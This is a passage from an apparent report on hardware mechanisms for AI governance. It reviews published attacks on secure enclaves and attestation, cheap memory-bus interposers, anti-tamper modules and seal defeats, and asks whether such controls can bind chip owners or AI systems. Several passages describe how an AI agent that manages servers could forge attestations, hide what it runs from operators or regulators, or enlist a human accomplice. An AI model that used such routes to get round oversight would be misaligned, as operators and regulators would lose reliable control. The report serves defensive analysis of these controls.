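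An attacker using Skyfall must control the hypervisor but not the BIOS, and can read protected data but not change it. The researchers at ETH Zurich and Google who discovered it recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. *SKYFALL* reports that they also recovered AMD's microcode updates in decrypted form. Encryption had kept outsiders from reading how those updates work. Decrypting them removes a protection based on outsiders' ignorance, rather than one based on restricted access or keys.

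AMD set out to fix both flaws and dated the first updates August 12, three months before the attacks became public. However, The Hacker News reported that server makers would receive the remaining firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to get it from the server makers.

All six attacks require control of the server from outside the enclave. A model running inside a protected virtual machine doesn't have that control, and neither does an agent that only uses the machine. An agent that manages the servers might, which would put it on the third rung of the ladder of adversaries. Operators can prevent these attacks by denying the system hypervisor and BIOS rights, as long as it cannot gain them for itself. Updates also help, and because attestations normally include the firmware version, a verifier can refuse any machine that lacks a fix.

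New flaws keep appearing partly because the processors are so complex. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the group behind Fabricked and Mior, explains that AMD's design already treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted but still lets both influence the connections between a processor's parts. The relevant settings are spread across dozens of components, and the group considers it impossible to test or formally verify them all at scale. If that is right, a lack of known flaws in one version of an enclave is weak evidence that the next version is secure.

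The long list of attacks on AMD does not show that Intel's TDX is safer. Schlüter and Shinde point out that Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no separate security processor as its root of trust. But on November 11, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in TDX software. They were among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed at the time, some of them still without a fix.

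According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when they checked the signature on new microcode, so they could accept microcode that AMD had not approved. This older flaw bears directly on license checks because a chip that checks a license performs the same kind of verification.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which it reaches over a set of connections called the memory bus. Enclaves encrypt data before it leaves the processor, so anyone with access to the bus should see only scrambled values. In four recent attacks, researchers defeated this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

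WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, affect servers with DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, compared what the two attacks achieved, and The Hacker News (2025) quoted Battering RAM's inventors on its price. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer kind of memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper device for DDR5 that can interfere with data as well as observe it. All four attacks also require control of the server's software.

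| Attack | Affected products | Equipment cost | Guarantees lost | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon servers | About $1,000 | Secrecy, and through it attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | SGX on the same servers, and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | $50 | Secrecy and integrity on SGX, attestation on SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
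| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers, and SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy on all three, attestation on SGX and TDX | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Integrity, plus secrecy and attestation on TDX | Both companies had advance notice |

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every available update and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. Requiring current firmware therefore protects a verifier from many software attacks but not from this one.

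DDRop also made physical attacks harder to notice. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which might have revealed the attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones had only read data.

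An AI system would still need a person to install the board, but a short visit is much easier to arrange than months in a laboratory. Inspections after maintenance and rules about who may enter a server room therefore matter as much as the encryption.

### Encrypted but out of date

DDRop depended on the absence of freshness, a guarantee that the processor can tell whether it is reading the latest value in memory or an old one. Encryption alone doesn't provide this. Suppose a program stores an account balance of $500 and later replaces it with $20. If the old encrypted value is still in memory, it will decrypt normally, and the program will carry on as though the account held $500. A usage meter kept in such memory could revert to an earlier count in the same way.

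The PIN counters in firmware TPMs had the same problem, although their manufacturers had at least tried to guarantee freshness. Manufacturers left that guarantee out of server enclaves. Chuang and colleagues explain that the original SGX, on personal computers, protected its memory against changes and against the return of old values, but could cover only 512 megabytes. For servers, Intel raised the limit to 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, and gave up those protections. Keysight adds that the encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a second.

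Intel and AMD also simplified the encryption by making it deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who cannot read the encrypted data can still learn something from seeing the same result twice. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 article, identifies this determinism as the root cause of WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

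An update could not remove either weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so those processors will always have the weakness. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that is both strong and fast enough for memory. Providing the same guarantees for an AI accelerator's own memory would be harder, because accelerators exchange data with their memory much faster than these processors do.

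TDX has an optional stronger mode that gives partial protection. In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another customer's protected memory. The stronger mode would have prevented this, but they could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had launched themselves. The option therefore protects one customer from an attack through another's machine, but not an outsider who relies on the machines' attestations.

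### What a verifier sees when attestation fails

If an enclave loses only its secrecy, the person whose data it held is harmed, but unreliable attestations harm everyone who depends on them, including a regulator in another country who has never seen the machine.

*TEE.fail* contains the clearest demonstration for AI. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor to attest to the environment around the accelerator. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's attestation, they could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They tried this with two applications, including an interface for a language model, and both passed Nvidia's check while running without enclave protection.

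Nvidia's attestation had a valid signature but described the wrong accelerator. A false statement about the server being checked made it and that accelerator look like one machine. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as explaining that Nvidia uses these virtual machines as its trust anchor. An accelerator's own keys can therefore be well protected and its attestation can still be used in a false report. Any service that combines evidence from Intel's processors and Nvidia's accelerators has to make sure that both come from the same machine.

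Many governance proposals would rely on such evidence. Suppose a treaty allows a laboratory to run only models that inspectors have approved, and each server attests to a hash of the model it has loaded. If the laboratory can forge attestations, the inspectors will see the approved hash whatever the servers are running. The same applies to attested computation counts and firmware versions. In each case a forged report would be worse than no report, because a missing report might prompt an inspection.

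TEE.fail extracted a single key that could sign false reports on any processor, even one with no enclave. DDRop extracted no such key, so each false report had to come from a machine with a board inside it. A regulator could limit the damage from a stolen key by keeping a register of processors and accepting only one machine per entry. A cheater would then need a separate key for every machine it wanted to hide.

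Fabricked and Mior both produced false attestations from software, without physical access to the machine. If an AI agent managed a vulnerable server, the operator might therefore be the one receiving false evidence about what the server was running.

The main version of Petrie's embedded off-switch avoids this risk, because a forged attestation would not produce a valid license. FlexHEG, location checks and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence are more exposed, since all three rely on statements the device signs.

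### From $170,000 to under $1,000

Chuang and colleagues attacked the memory bus with second-hand parts costing under $1,000, which weakens the common defense that physical attacks on enclaves cost too much to worry about. They trace the usual estimate for the equipment, about $170,000, to a 2020 paper, and their own attack worked on a newer generation of memory.

An amateur, the term the RAND report uses for one of its classes of attacker, can now afford equipment that had seemed to require at least a crime syndicate's budget. An amateur would probably still lack the skill to develop such an attack in a few days. But attackers need less skill once someone publishes a design, as the DDRop team did. The team's $159 figure excludes research and assembly labor, but other people can now skip most of the research.

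Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop to a large overestimate in the old figure, not to falling prices. That is more troubling for security arguments than a gradual fall in prices, which would at least be predictable. The $170,000 was the cost of the cheapest method anyone had described, but enclave users treated it as the lowest cost possible.

Chuang and colleagues cite the technical paper of Secret Network, a blockchain project with a market value of $57 million, as an example of the argument that such attacks need expensive laboratory equipment. They extracted a key from one of the network's machines and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. Every participating machine held the same master key, so an attacker had to pay for an attack on only one machine to compromise them all.

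Petrie's billion-dollar project could not afford $170,000 for each of 10,000 chips. It could easily afford $1,000 per chip, although it would still need people to visit thousands of machines. Estimates for flexHEG casings and embedded off-switches deserve even more caution because they are not based on tests. A regulator who relies on such an estimate should pay independent teams to try to beat it, and should plan for one of them to succeed.

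### Is it fair to exclude physical attacks?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings, but say that physical attacks are outside their enclaves' threat model. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier statements on WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to be the company's answer to Battering RAM, rules out a fix for the same reason. DDRop would also be outside the threat model, since it requires someone to install a device.

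The manufacturers have a reasonable case. AMD's notices cite a technical paper from 2020, so the company did not set the limits of its protection after the attacks to avoid blame. Intel and AMD designed server enclaves for data centers whose operators provide physical security, but several of the projects that Chuang and colleagues examined accepted machines from anyone, anywhere, as long as the attestation looked right. Fully protecting memory would also have required much smaller enclaves, which most cloud customers would not have wanted.

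But these products are meant to protect customers' data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might briefly get access to a server, including rogue technicians, suppliers who handle it in transit, and authorities with legal powers. The official threat model treats the provider's hypervisor as untrusted but assumes its staff won't open the machine. That assumption is reasonable when the adversary is a remote hacker who has taken over the provider's software, but it makes little sense if the provider itself is dishonest.

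AMD may release updates even for attacks that it places outside its threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access as out of scope, but AMD offers updates against it, the first dated December 2025. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* also excludes certain leaks that a malicious hypervisor could exploit without physical access. "Out of scope" therefore means that AMD doesn't promise to protect against an attack, not that the attack is impractical or impossible to fix.

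The manufacturers have stated in writing that their enclaves are not meant to withstand a person who can open the machine. This exclusion is fair as a warning to cloud customers, but much less so as part of a promise to protect data from the cloud provider, because many buyers will not read the technical paper. For anyone who wants to bind a chip's owner, the exclusion matters whether or not it is fair, because the owner can open the machine.

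The exclusion of physical attacks matters less when the owner is honest and the control is supposed to bind an AI system. The owner can then provide the guards and locks that Intel and AMD assume. The remaining risks are software vulnerabilities, which the manufacturers do try to fix, and the possibility that the AI system finds a human accomplice.

Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed their findings, several blockchain projects that use enclaves started checking that machines were in recognized cloud data centers, or moved toward accepting only listed processors in known secure locations. These checks make sense for a customer who trusts the data center, but they rely on trust in the operator, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. A regulator who wants to restrain the data center's owner therefore gains little from them without inspectors or some other independent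 presence on site.

### Intel's plan to end SGX

In October 2026, Intel announced it would phase out SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include it and that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Intel wants to concentrate on TDX, which it plans to expand for cloud computing, business software and AI agents. The planned additions include trusted connections to other devices and cryptography that should resist quantum computers.

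The reported reasons for Intel's decision concern how customers use servers, not past attacks. Cloud companies rent out whole virtual machines, which TDX protects as they are, while SGX protects selected parts of an application. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

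Moving from SGX to TDX will not by itself prevent physical attacks, since TEE.fail and DDRop broke both. Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for both products depends on the same Intel-signed enclave, so a single stolen key let them forge reports for either. Intel will presumably need a different basis for TDX attestation once its processors no longer support SGX, and researchers will have to examine the replacement from the beginning.

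Intel's timetable is also awkward for regulators. Hardened AI chips may not be in widespread use until the early 2030s, so a control that relied on SGX could lose Intel's support at about the time it reached most of the world's AI chips.

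## How have anti-tamper modules held up?

Anti-tamper modules are built to withstand people who can open the machine, whom Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. The best have a stronger record than TPMs or enclaves, since nobody has publicly defeated the casing of the most highly certified modules on sale. But researchers who tested hundreds of security seals, the cheapest form of tamper evidence, defeated every one, usually within minutes.

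### How a module detects an intrusion

Banks were the first big commercial customers for anti-tamper modules. In the 1970s they concluded that ordinary operating systems could not protect customers' PINs from bank staff, so they moved their cryptographic keys into separate computers in metal boxes, now called hardware security modules. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how the boxes developed. In the earliest ones, opening the lid erased the keys by cutting power to the memory that held them. Manufacturers later added light and tilt sensors and set the electronics in hard epoxy. These measures did not stop a maintenance engineer left alone with the module, so manufacturers added a conductive mesh to the better products.

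The IBM 4758, the leading module of the early 2000s, is the best-documented example. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes its mesh as four overlapping zigzag conductors in a flexible sheet around the electronics. A filling of chemically similar material makes the conductors hard to find and easy to break. A module of this kind protects its keys in three steps:

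1. A battery-powered circuit measures the mesh continuously, even when the module is unplugged.
2. Cutting or drilling into the casing damages the conductors and changes the measurement.
3. The circuit erases the keys before the intruder can reach the memory.

The 4758 also has sensors for cold and radiation, because either can make memory retain data that should have disappeared. Metal shielding and a filter on the power supply reduce side-channel leaks.

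A more sensitive alarm catches more intruders but also erases more keys by mistake. Anderson considers temperature the worst cause of false alarms. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases its keys when frozen may not survive ordinary shipping. Some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay no longer worked when they arrived.

### Making the casing the key

Casings that generate their own key use a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. At start-up, the device measures its casing, corrects for small errors, and turns the result into a key that decrypts its contents. Drilling changes the measurements, so the device can't recreate the key. The device doesn't need a battery because it has no stored key to erase.

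Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that research should move toward enclosures that don't need a battery. A battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, and complicates storage and shipping. It also supplies so little power that the alarm circuit cannot measure the mesh very sensitively. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) presents a cover without a battery and notes that conventional enclosures also require specialized manufacturing equipment.

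PUFs have their own problems. Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key can take seconds, while an active alarm responds in about a millisecond, so a good enclosure might need both. The chip also has to hold the key while using it. Anderson adds that a PUF depends on variations that chip factories try to eliminate, so better manufacturing could weaken it. Researchers have also used machine learning to model some challenge-response PUFs. Those PUFs were circuits on chips, not casings, but the result shows that someone who analyzes enough of a PUF's responses may be able to predict others.

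Losing a key protects an AI chip's secrets, but it disables the chip only if the chip cannot run without the data that the key decrypts. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware so that the chip depends on the key, but they doubt this would stop a sophisticated adversary, which would need only one copy of the firmware for all its chips.

### The FIPS 140 levels

The US government certifies cryptographic modules under a standard called FIPS 140, and licensed laboratories do the testing. The 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, set out four levels of physical protection:

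| Level | What the module must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or a coating that shows damage |
| 3 | A strong casing or hard potting, with erasure of keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

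At level 4, testers try to get through the casing and check how the module behaves outside its normal operating conditions. According to the University of Cambridge researchers, manufacturers must also use formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking a design.

Level 4 is much more than one step above level 3, because IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels and the government adopted only the first three and the last. Anderson reports that experts often found level-3 modules easy to attack, sometimes with just a Swiss army knife. Many of the better commercial products fell between the two levels, at what the industry called level 3.5. Buyers often don't know about this gap, and many want a certificate mainly to satisfy an auditor. A rule that required a "FIPS-certified" casing for AI chips without specifying a level could therefore be met with very weak protection.

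Certificates also go out of date. Weingart, who designed the 4758, wrote in 2000 that any evaluation of physical security must be repeated periodically and that the government planned to review FIPS 140 every five years. The next version appeared in 2001, but its successor, FIPS 140-3, did not take effect until 2019. By then, critics had complained that the standard focused on outdated technology and omitted attacks through a module's commands.

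### A strong casing around weak software

The 4758 was the first commercial product certified at the highest level, which made it a prominent target. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005, and "never figured out how to attack the hardware". But they found a way to extract its keys through the software that banks used to give it commands.

The attack required an insider with one particular permission and about 20 minutes of access to the module. The insider also needed a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing time, according to the University of Cambridge account. In a later paper, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond reduced the access to a single 10-minute session. The stolen keys could reveal the PINs of tens of thousands of accounts. The researchers estimated that three or four people in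 a typical bank would have the necessary permissions.

IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year before the researchers published theirs, and released a fix in February 2002. That month, IBM's Todd Arnold (2002) told the Bugtraq security mailing list that nobody had reported an attack on a 4758 by this method. The lack of reports is limited reassurance, because the researchers had warned that such a theft would leave no evidence. A bank would notice only when customers complained about missing money.

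No certified part of the 4758 had failed. The hardware and firmware had passed at level 4 and the operating system at level 3, but nobody had evaluated the banking software. A Gemalto module had a similar weakness. In 2019, two researchers found a software flaw that let them install their own firmware on it and extract all its secrets. They found the flaw by testing a simulated version of the module that came with the developers' kit, then tried it on a real one.

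These software attacks are more relevant to an AI system than any attack on a casing, because the system may have permission to send commands to a module. Each security block in Petrie's embedded off-switch accepts only one kind of message, a license, so relatively little software is needed that could contain flaws. A flexHEG guarantee processor would also have to handle firmware updates, declarations about planned work and logs from other accelerators.

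flexHEG's rules can be changed later, which is one of its main attractions but carries a similar risk. Anderson recalls that Visa occasionally required banks' security modules to support new operations, which introduced new weaknesses in all of them at once. Some banks ended up buying firewalls to protect the modules.

### Smartcards and payment terminals

Smartcards put a whole security module on one small chip. Billions of them exist, compared with tens of thousands of hardware security modules, so attackers have had far more practice at breaking them. When Anderson asked a salesman in 1986 why the cards were secure, the salesman replied that the machinery to make them cost $20 million. Industry executives later admitted that no customer had been willing to pay for serious security until about 1995.

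Satellite television broadcasters gave subscribers cards that unlocked the channels they had paid for, but often had rights to a program in only one or two countries. In 1993 they encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been watching on British channels, and many engineering students began looking for flaws in the cards. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a pirate who broke one card could sell many copies, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only one account.

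By Anderson's account, smartcards became harder to attack and then began to get easier again. In 2001 he knew of no technology that would protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007, such an attacker might need a year and more than $1 million, and might still fail. In the 2020 edition he reported that attackers were catching up. Laboratories in China charged 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a chip's circuits, or about $30,000 for a typical card with 100,000 gates. He expected the total cost of cloning a card to keep falling, perhaps to a few thousand dollars.

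Expert opinion did not reliably predict which chips would survive attack. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance — a Cautionary Note* describes attacks on a range of security chips, including one that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available. Payment terminals, which read bank cards in shops, have varied widely in how well they resist tampering, and Anderson describes some as trivial to compromise.

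The pay-TV industry eventually reduced its losses, partly with better chips but largely by taking pirates to court. A regulator can do the same to a company, but not to a hostile state or an AI system.

### Seals

A seal only records entry, so defeating it means opening it and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. A team based first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne spent nearly two decades testing how hard this is.

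*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) demonstrated 132 ways to defeat 94 kinds of seal, with at least one for each kind. An experienced person working alone needed an average of 4.3 minutes and $56 of tools and supplies. The fastest attack took three seconds and the slowest just over two hours. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about one second to the attack. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) tested another 198 seals and defeated all of them with low-tech methods.

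By 2010 Johnston and Warner's team had results for 244 designs, 19 percent of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (2010) puts the average attack time at 1.4 minutes and the median at 43 seconds. Half the attacks took no more than 12 minutes to devise. The team also had a college student tamper with packages using simple methods, and 71 tamper-detection specialists did no better than chance at identifying them.

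These times come from practiced attackers, and how well a seal works depends heavily on how people inspect it. Johnston and Warner say most of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures if inspectors know what to look for and get hands-on training. But the 2002 study found that users almost never made such improvements.

The results weaken the case for putting seals on AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne accept that some seals can be broken but think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. At 1.4 minutes per seal, one person could get past 10,000 seals in about 233 hours, or roughly six working weeks, though altering the hardware underneath would take much longer. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from cameras, witnesses and surprise inspections.

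Johnston and Warner propose a better kind of seal that works on the same principle as a module that erases its keys. An ordinary seal stores evidence of tampering, which an intruder can hide or forge. Their "anti-evidence" seal holds a secret showing that nobody has opened it, and opening it destroys the secret. An intruder then has no evidence to hide and cannot recreate the secret. One prototype used about $6 of parts. The researchers admit that these seals have problems with battery life, false alarms and the handling of secret codes, and they complain that nobody is interested in better seals.

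### Nuclear weapons and military hardware

Military hardware might provide the best evidence of what determined governments can achieve, but very little of that evidence is public. Many US nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without a code. The US military also builds anti-tamper protection into some weapons in case an enemy captures them or a foreign buyer takes them apart. The government has not published detailed designs or test results for either.

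Weingart noted in 2000 that the US government had been working on physical security for more than 25 years and that its results were still classified. Petrie and Aarne mention rumors of more advanced government projects. Anderson describes military memory chips sealed in steel cans with a thermite charge that burns hot enough to destroy the chip without letting gas escape. This shows that a small component can be made to destroy itself, but not how often that works when an enemy has time to prepare.

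The Clipper chip is a rare case in which the government made a public claim about tamper resistance. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting this encryption chip in communications equipment so that the FBI could read messages when necessary. Officials said its casing would withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary". Anderson repeatedly tried to get a sample and never could. As with the 4758, the flaw that a researcher soon found was in another part of the design, the way the chip gave the FBI access, rather than in the physical protection. It let users encrypt messages that the FBI could not read.

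Even a perfect record for nuclear locks would be hard to apply to AI chips. Armed guards protect the weapons, and their owner wants the locks to work. An AI chip's casing might have to resist tampering by the chip's owner for years, in the owner's building.

### Why has nobody broken the best modules?

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level-4 certification, from IBM and Private Machines. They found no publicly known break of any of them, which could have several explanations besides the devices' strength.

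Few people have tried to break into a 4758. Each one cost about $4,000 and a failed attempt could destroy it, so practice was much more expensive than with smartcards. The Cambridge group's five years of failed attempts are the best public evidence that the casing was strong, but this was one academic group working on one model, and laboratory techniques have improved since. Anderson saw the effect of such improvements after advising the chipmaker Actel on a design in 2001. The designers blocked every attack they knew about, but one of his colleagues later extracted the chip's keys with a technique that didn't exist when they designed it.

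Successful attackers may also have kept quiet. An intelligence agency that could open a bank's security module would have good reason to hide the fact, and the bank might never find out.

Low value is a less convincing explanation, since one key in a bank's module could expose tens of thousands of accounts. But thieves could use corrupt insiders or flawed software, so they had little need to attack the casing. AI chips might be different. If designers made the software very secure, people who wanted to unlock restricted chips would have more reason to attack the casing, and the asking prices in China suggest they could afford to spend heavily.

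A failed attack is informative if the attackers were skilled, had enough time and money, and reported what they tried. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, therefore goes too far in claiming that every security device has vulnerabilities and that an assessment that finds none is worthless. The Cambridge work largely meets those conditions for a university-sized attacker in the early 2000s, but no published work comes close to meeting them for a state.

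Petrie and Aarne's judgment that states can probably defeat the best enclosures is therefore an informed guess. The cost per device, which matters most for a fleet of AI chips, is still unknown.

### Would this protection work for AI chips?

The 4758 was a plug-in card with its electronics encased in solid material. A rack of 72 accelerators can't be encased in epoxy this way because, at up to 1,200 watts per chip, it would produce up to about 86 kilowatts of heat.

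Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the casing. It could fit between the chip and its cooler if it were very thin and conducted heat well, or it could surround both if air or liquid could pass through the wall. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, along with radio measurements to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, a closed loop inside the casing could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Neither proposal has a record like the 4758's. Heat could also cause false alarms, because Petrie and Aarne list rapid temperature change as a possible sign of tampering, and an accelerator heats up quickly whenever it starts a demanding job.

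Repairs are the second obstacle. Older banking modules were vulnerable because engineers had to open them to change the battery. As Anderson explained in an earlier paper, manufacturers solved this by moving the battery outside and leaving nothing serviceable inside. Opening a module then turned it into "a door-stop". Losing a $4,000 card that rarely fails is acceptable, but losing a $34,000 accelerator or a rack costing about $4 million is less so.

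The interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training give an idea of how often hardware fails. At most 363 of the 466 were confirmed hardware faults, spread over 16,000 accelerators and 54 days:

- per accelerator: 363 ÷ 16,000 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.15 faults a year
- per rack of 72: 0.15 × 72 ≈ 11 faults a year

At that rate, an accelerator in its own casing would average less than one fault in a five-year working life, while a sealed rack would average about 55. Some faults could be fixed without opening the casing, because they involve cables or network equipment outside it, and a restart may clear others. Still, the estimate suggests that sealing a whole rack is practical only if it can keep working with several dead accelerators inside. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. They expect this to be easier in Nvidia's racks, where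 accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

A single breach of a casing around a whole rack would also expose everything inside, and spares would not solve that problem. A casing on the chip itself would take longer to develop, but it could be in place early in the supply chain, and tampering with it would probably require advanced laboratory tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two, so that an attacker would have to get laboratory tools past the outer casing before starting on the inner one.

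O'Gara and colleagues list tamper protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges for AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods and could be deployed within one to three years. They want an independent team to attack it before anyone relies on it. They suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could stop a state that openly breaks its promises. Under a treaty, however, those governments would be among the parties the enclosure had to bind.

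## Can a control hold when its design is fully known?

The makers of the best anti-tamper modules keep their designs largely secret. Cryptographers instead assume that the attacker knows the design. This assumption dates to 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, including one that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

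The reasons are mostly practical. A design is hard to keep secret because many people work on it and every customer receives a copy, and replacing it after a leak can take years. A key is a short number that few people need to know, and its owner can usually change it quickly. The principle also suits an AI system that can study its own hardware, because nobody can be sure how much it has worked out. It is safer to assume that the system knows the whole design and ask what would still stop it.

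### What the design gives away

Some protections lose much more than others when an adversary has the full design.

| Protection | Example | What the design reveals | What the adversary still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layout or method | An undocumented sensor, or a secret test for forbidden work | The protection itself, on every device of that model | Often only the means to act on the knowledge |
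| Secret stored on the device | An attestation key | Where the secret is and what guards it | A way to extract it, from each device separately if the secrets differ |
| Public-key check with no stored secret | A license check | The public key and the location of the check | The signing key, or a way to alter the circuits |

The main block in Petrie's embedded off-switch belongs in the last row because it stores no secret. Petrie puts the public key in fixed wiring so that nobody can load a different one, but this means the regulator can't replace it either. Kerckhoffs's principle is attractive partly because keys are easy to change, whereas here a stolen signing key would stay useful for the chips' whole working life. That strengthens the case for using different keys for different batches.

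The design also rests on several assumptions that its public-key check cannot guarantee:

- **The signing key is neither stolen nor lost.** Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate in signing. Encrypted backups in different places would guard against the loss of every copy, which would permanently disable the chips, but each backup is one more thing to steal.
- **The nonces do not repeat.** A block can combine the output of several random number generators, so that one biased generator does not spoil the result.
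- **Every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks.** Auditors would have to check the whole layout, including the parts that have nothing to do with security.
- **The factory makes what the designers drew.** Petrie would take apart a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1 percent of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. At $34,000 per chip, the sample would cost about $10 million before anyone examined it.

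Only the first of these depends on keeping something secret.

### The case for open designs

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for mistakes and rivals look for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne consider flexHEG's guarantee processor a good candidate for publication because it can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its maker could publish it without revealing trade secrets. Publishing the design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it, so they would also compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to run the rules on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Its more uniform structure might make hidden changes easier to spot.

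Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that OpenTitan, the first open-source root of trust in silicon, was shipping in Chromebooks after seven years of work. In March 2026, Google expected to start using the chip in its data centers later that year. More than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and exercise over 90 percent of its code and functions, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the design's flaws the tests find.

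OpenTitan is also designed to serve its owner. Google advertises that buyers can take full control of the chip and choose when to update it, whereas a regulator would want to make updates compulsory. A license check could reuse the engineering, but the owner could no longer have final control over the chip.

Caliptra, a related project, is closer to AI accelerators. Microsoft founded it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022 to produce a root of trust that manufacturers can build into their own data-center chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists graphics processors, which include Nvidia's accelerators, among the intended devices. The specification, circuit design and firmware are all public, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the circuit design that October. Caliptra shows that the largest chip companies are willing to publish the design of the component a license check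 would depend on, although it doesn't enforce licenses itself.

Reading a design cannot reveal everything about how a physical chip behaves. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested production chips against attackers with physical access and advanced equipment. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains OpenTitan, and the tests are public, so other laboratories can repeat them. It concludes that the security model is robust, but its summary does not list the weaknesses it found or what it would cost to exploit them, which a regulator would need to know.

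### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, has run the best public test of inviting attacks. Its RP2350 is a simple processor that costs about $1.10, with secure boot and detectors for voltage disturbances. Shortly after launching it in August 2024, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. The company announced four winners in *Security through transparency* and paid each of them the full $20,000.

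All the successful attacks required physical access to the chip. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that defeated secure boot despite the chip's dedicated defenses, and another technique for reading its permanent memory directly. The company concluded that it had overestimated how well its voltage detectors worked and how much laser attacks cost. It learned this by paying $80,000 in prizes. Users of secure enclaves relied on an inflated estimate of attack costs for years before learning it was wrong.

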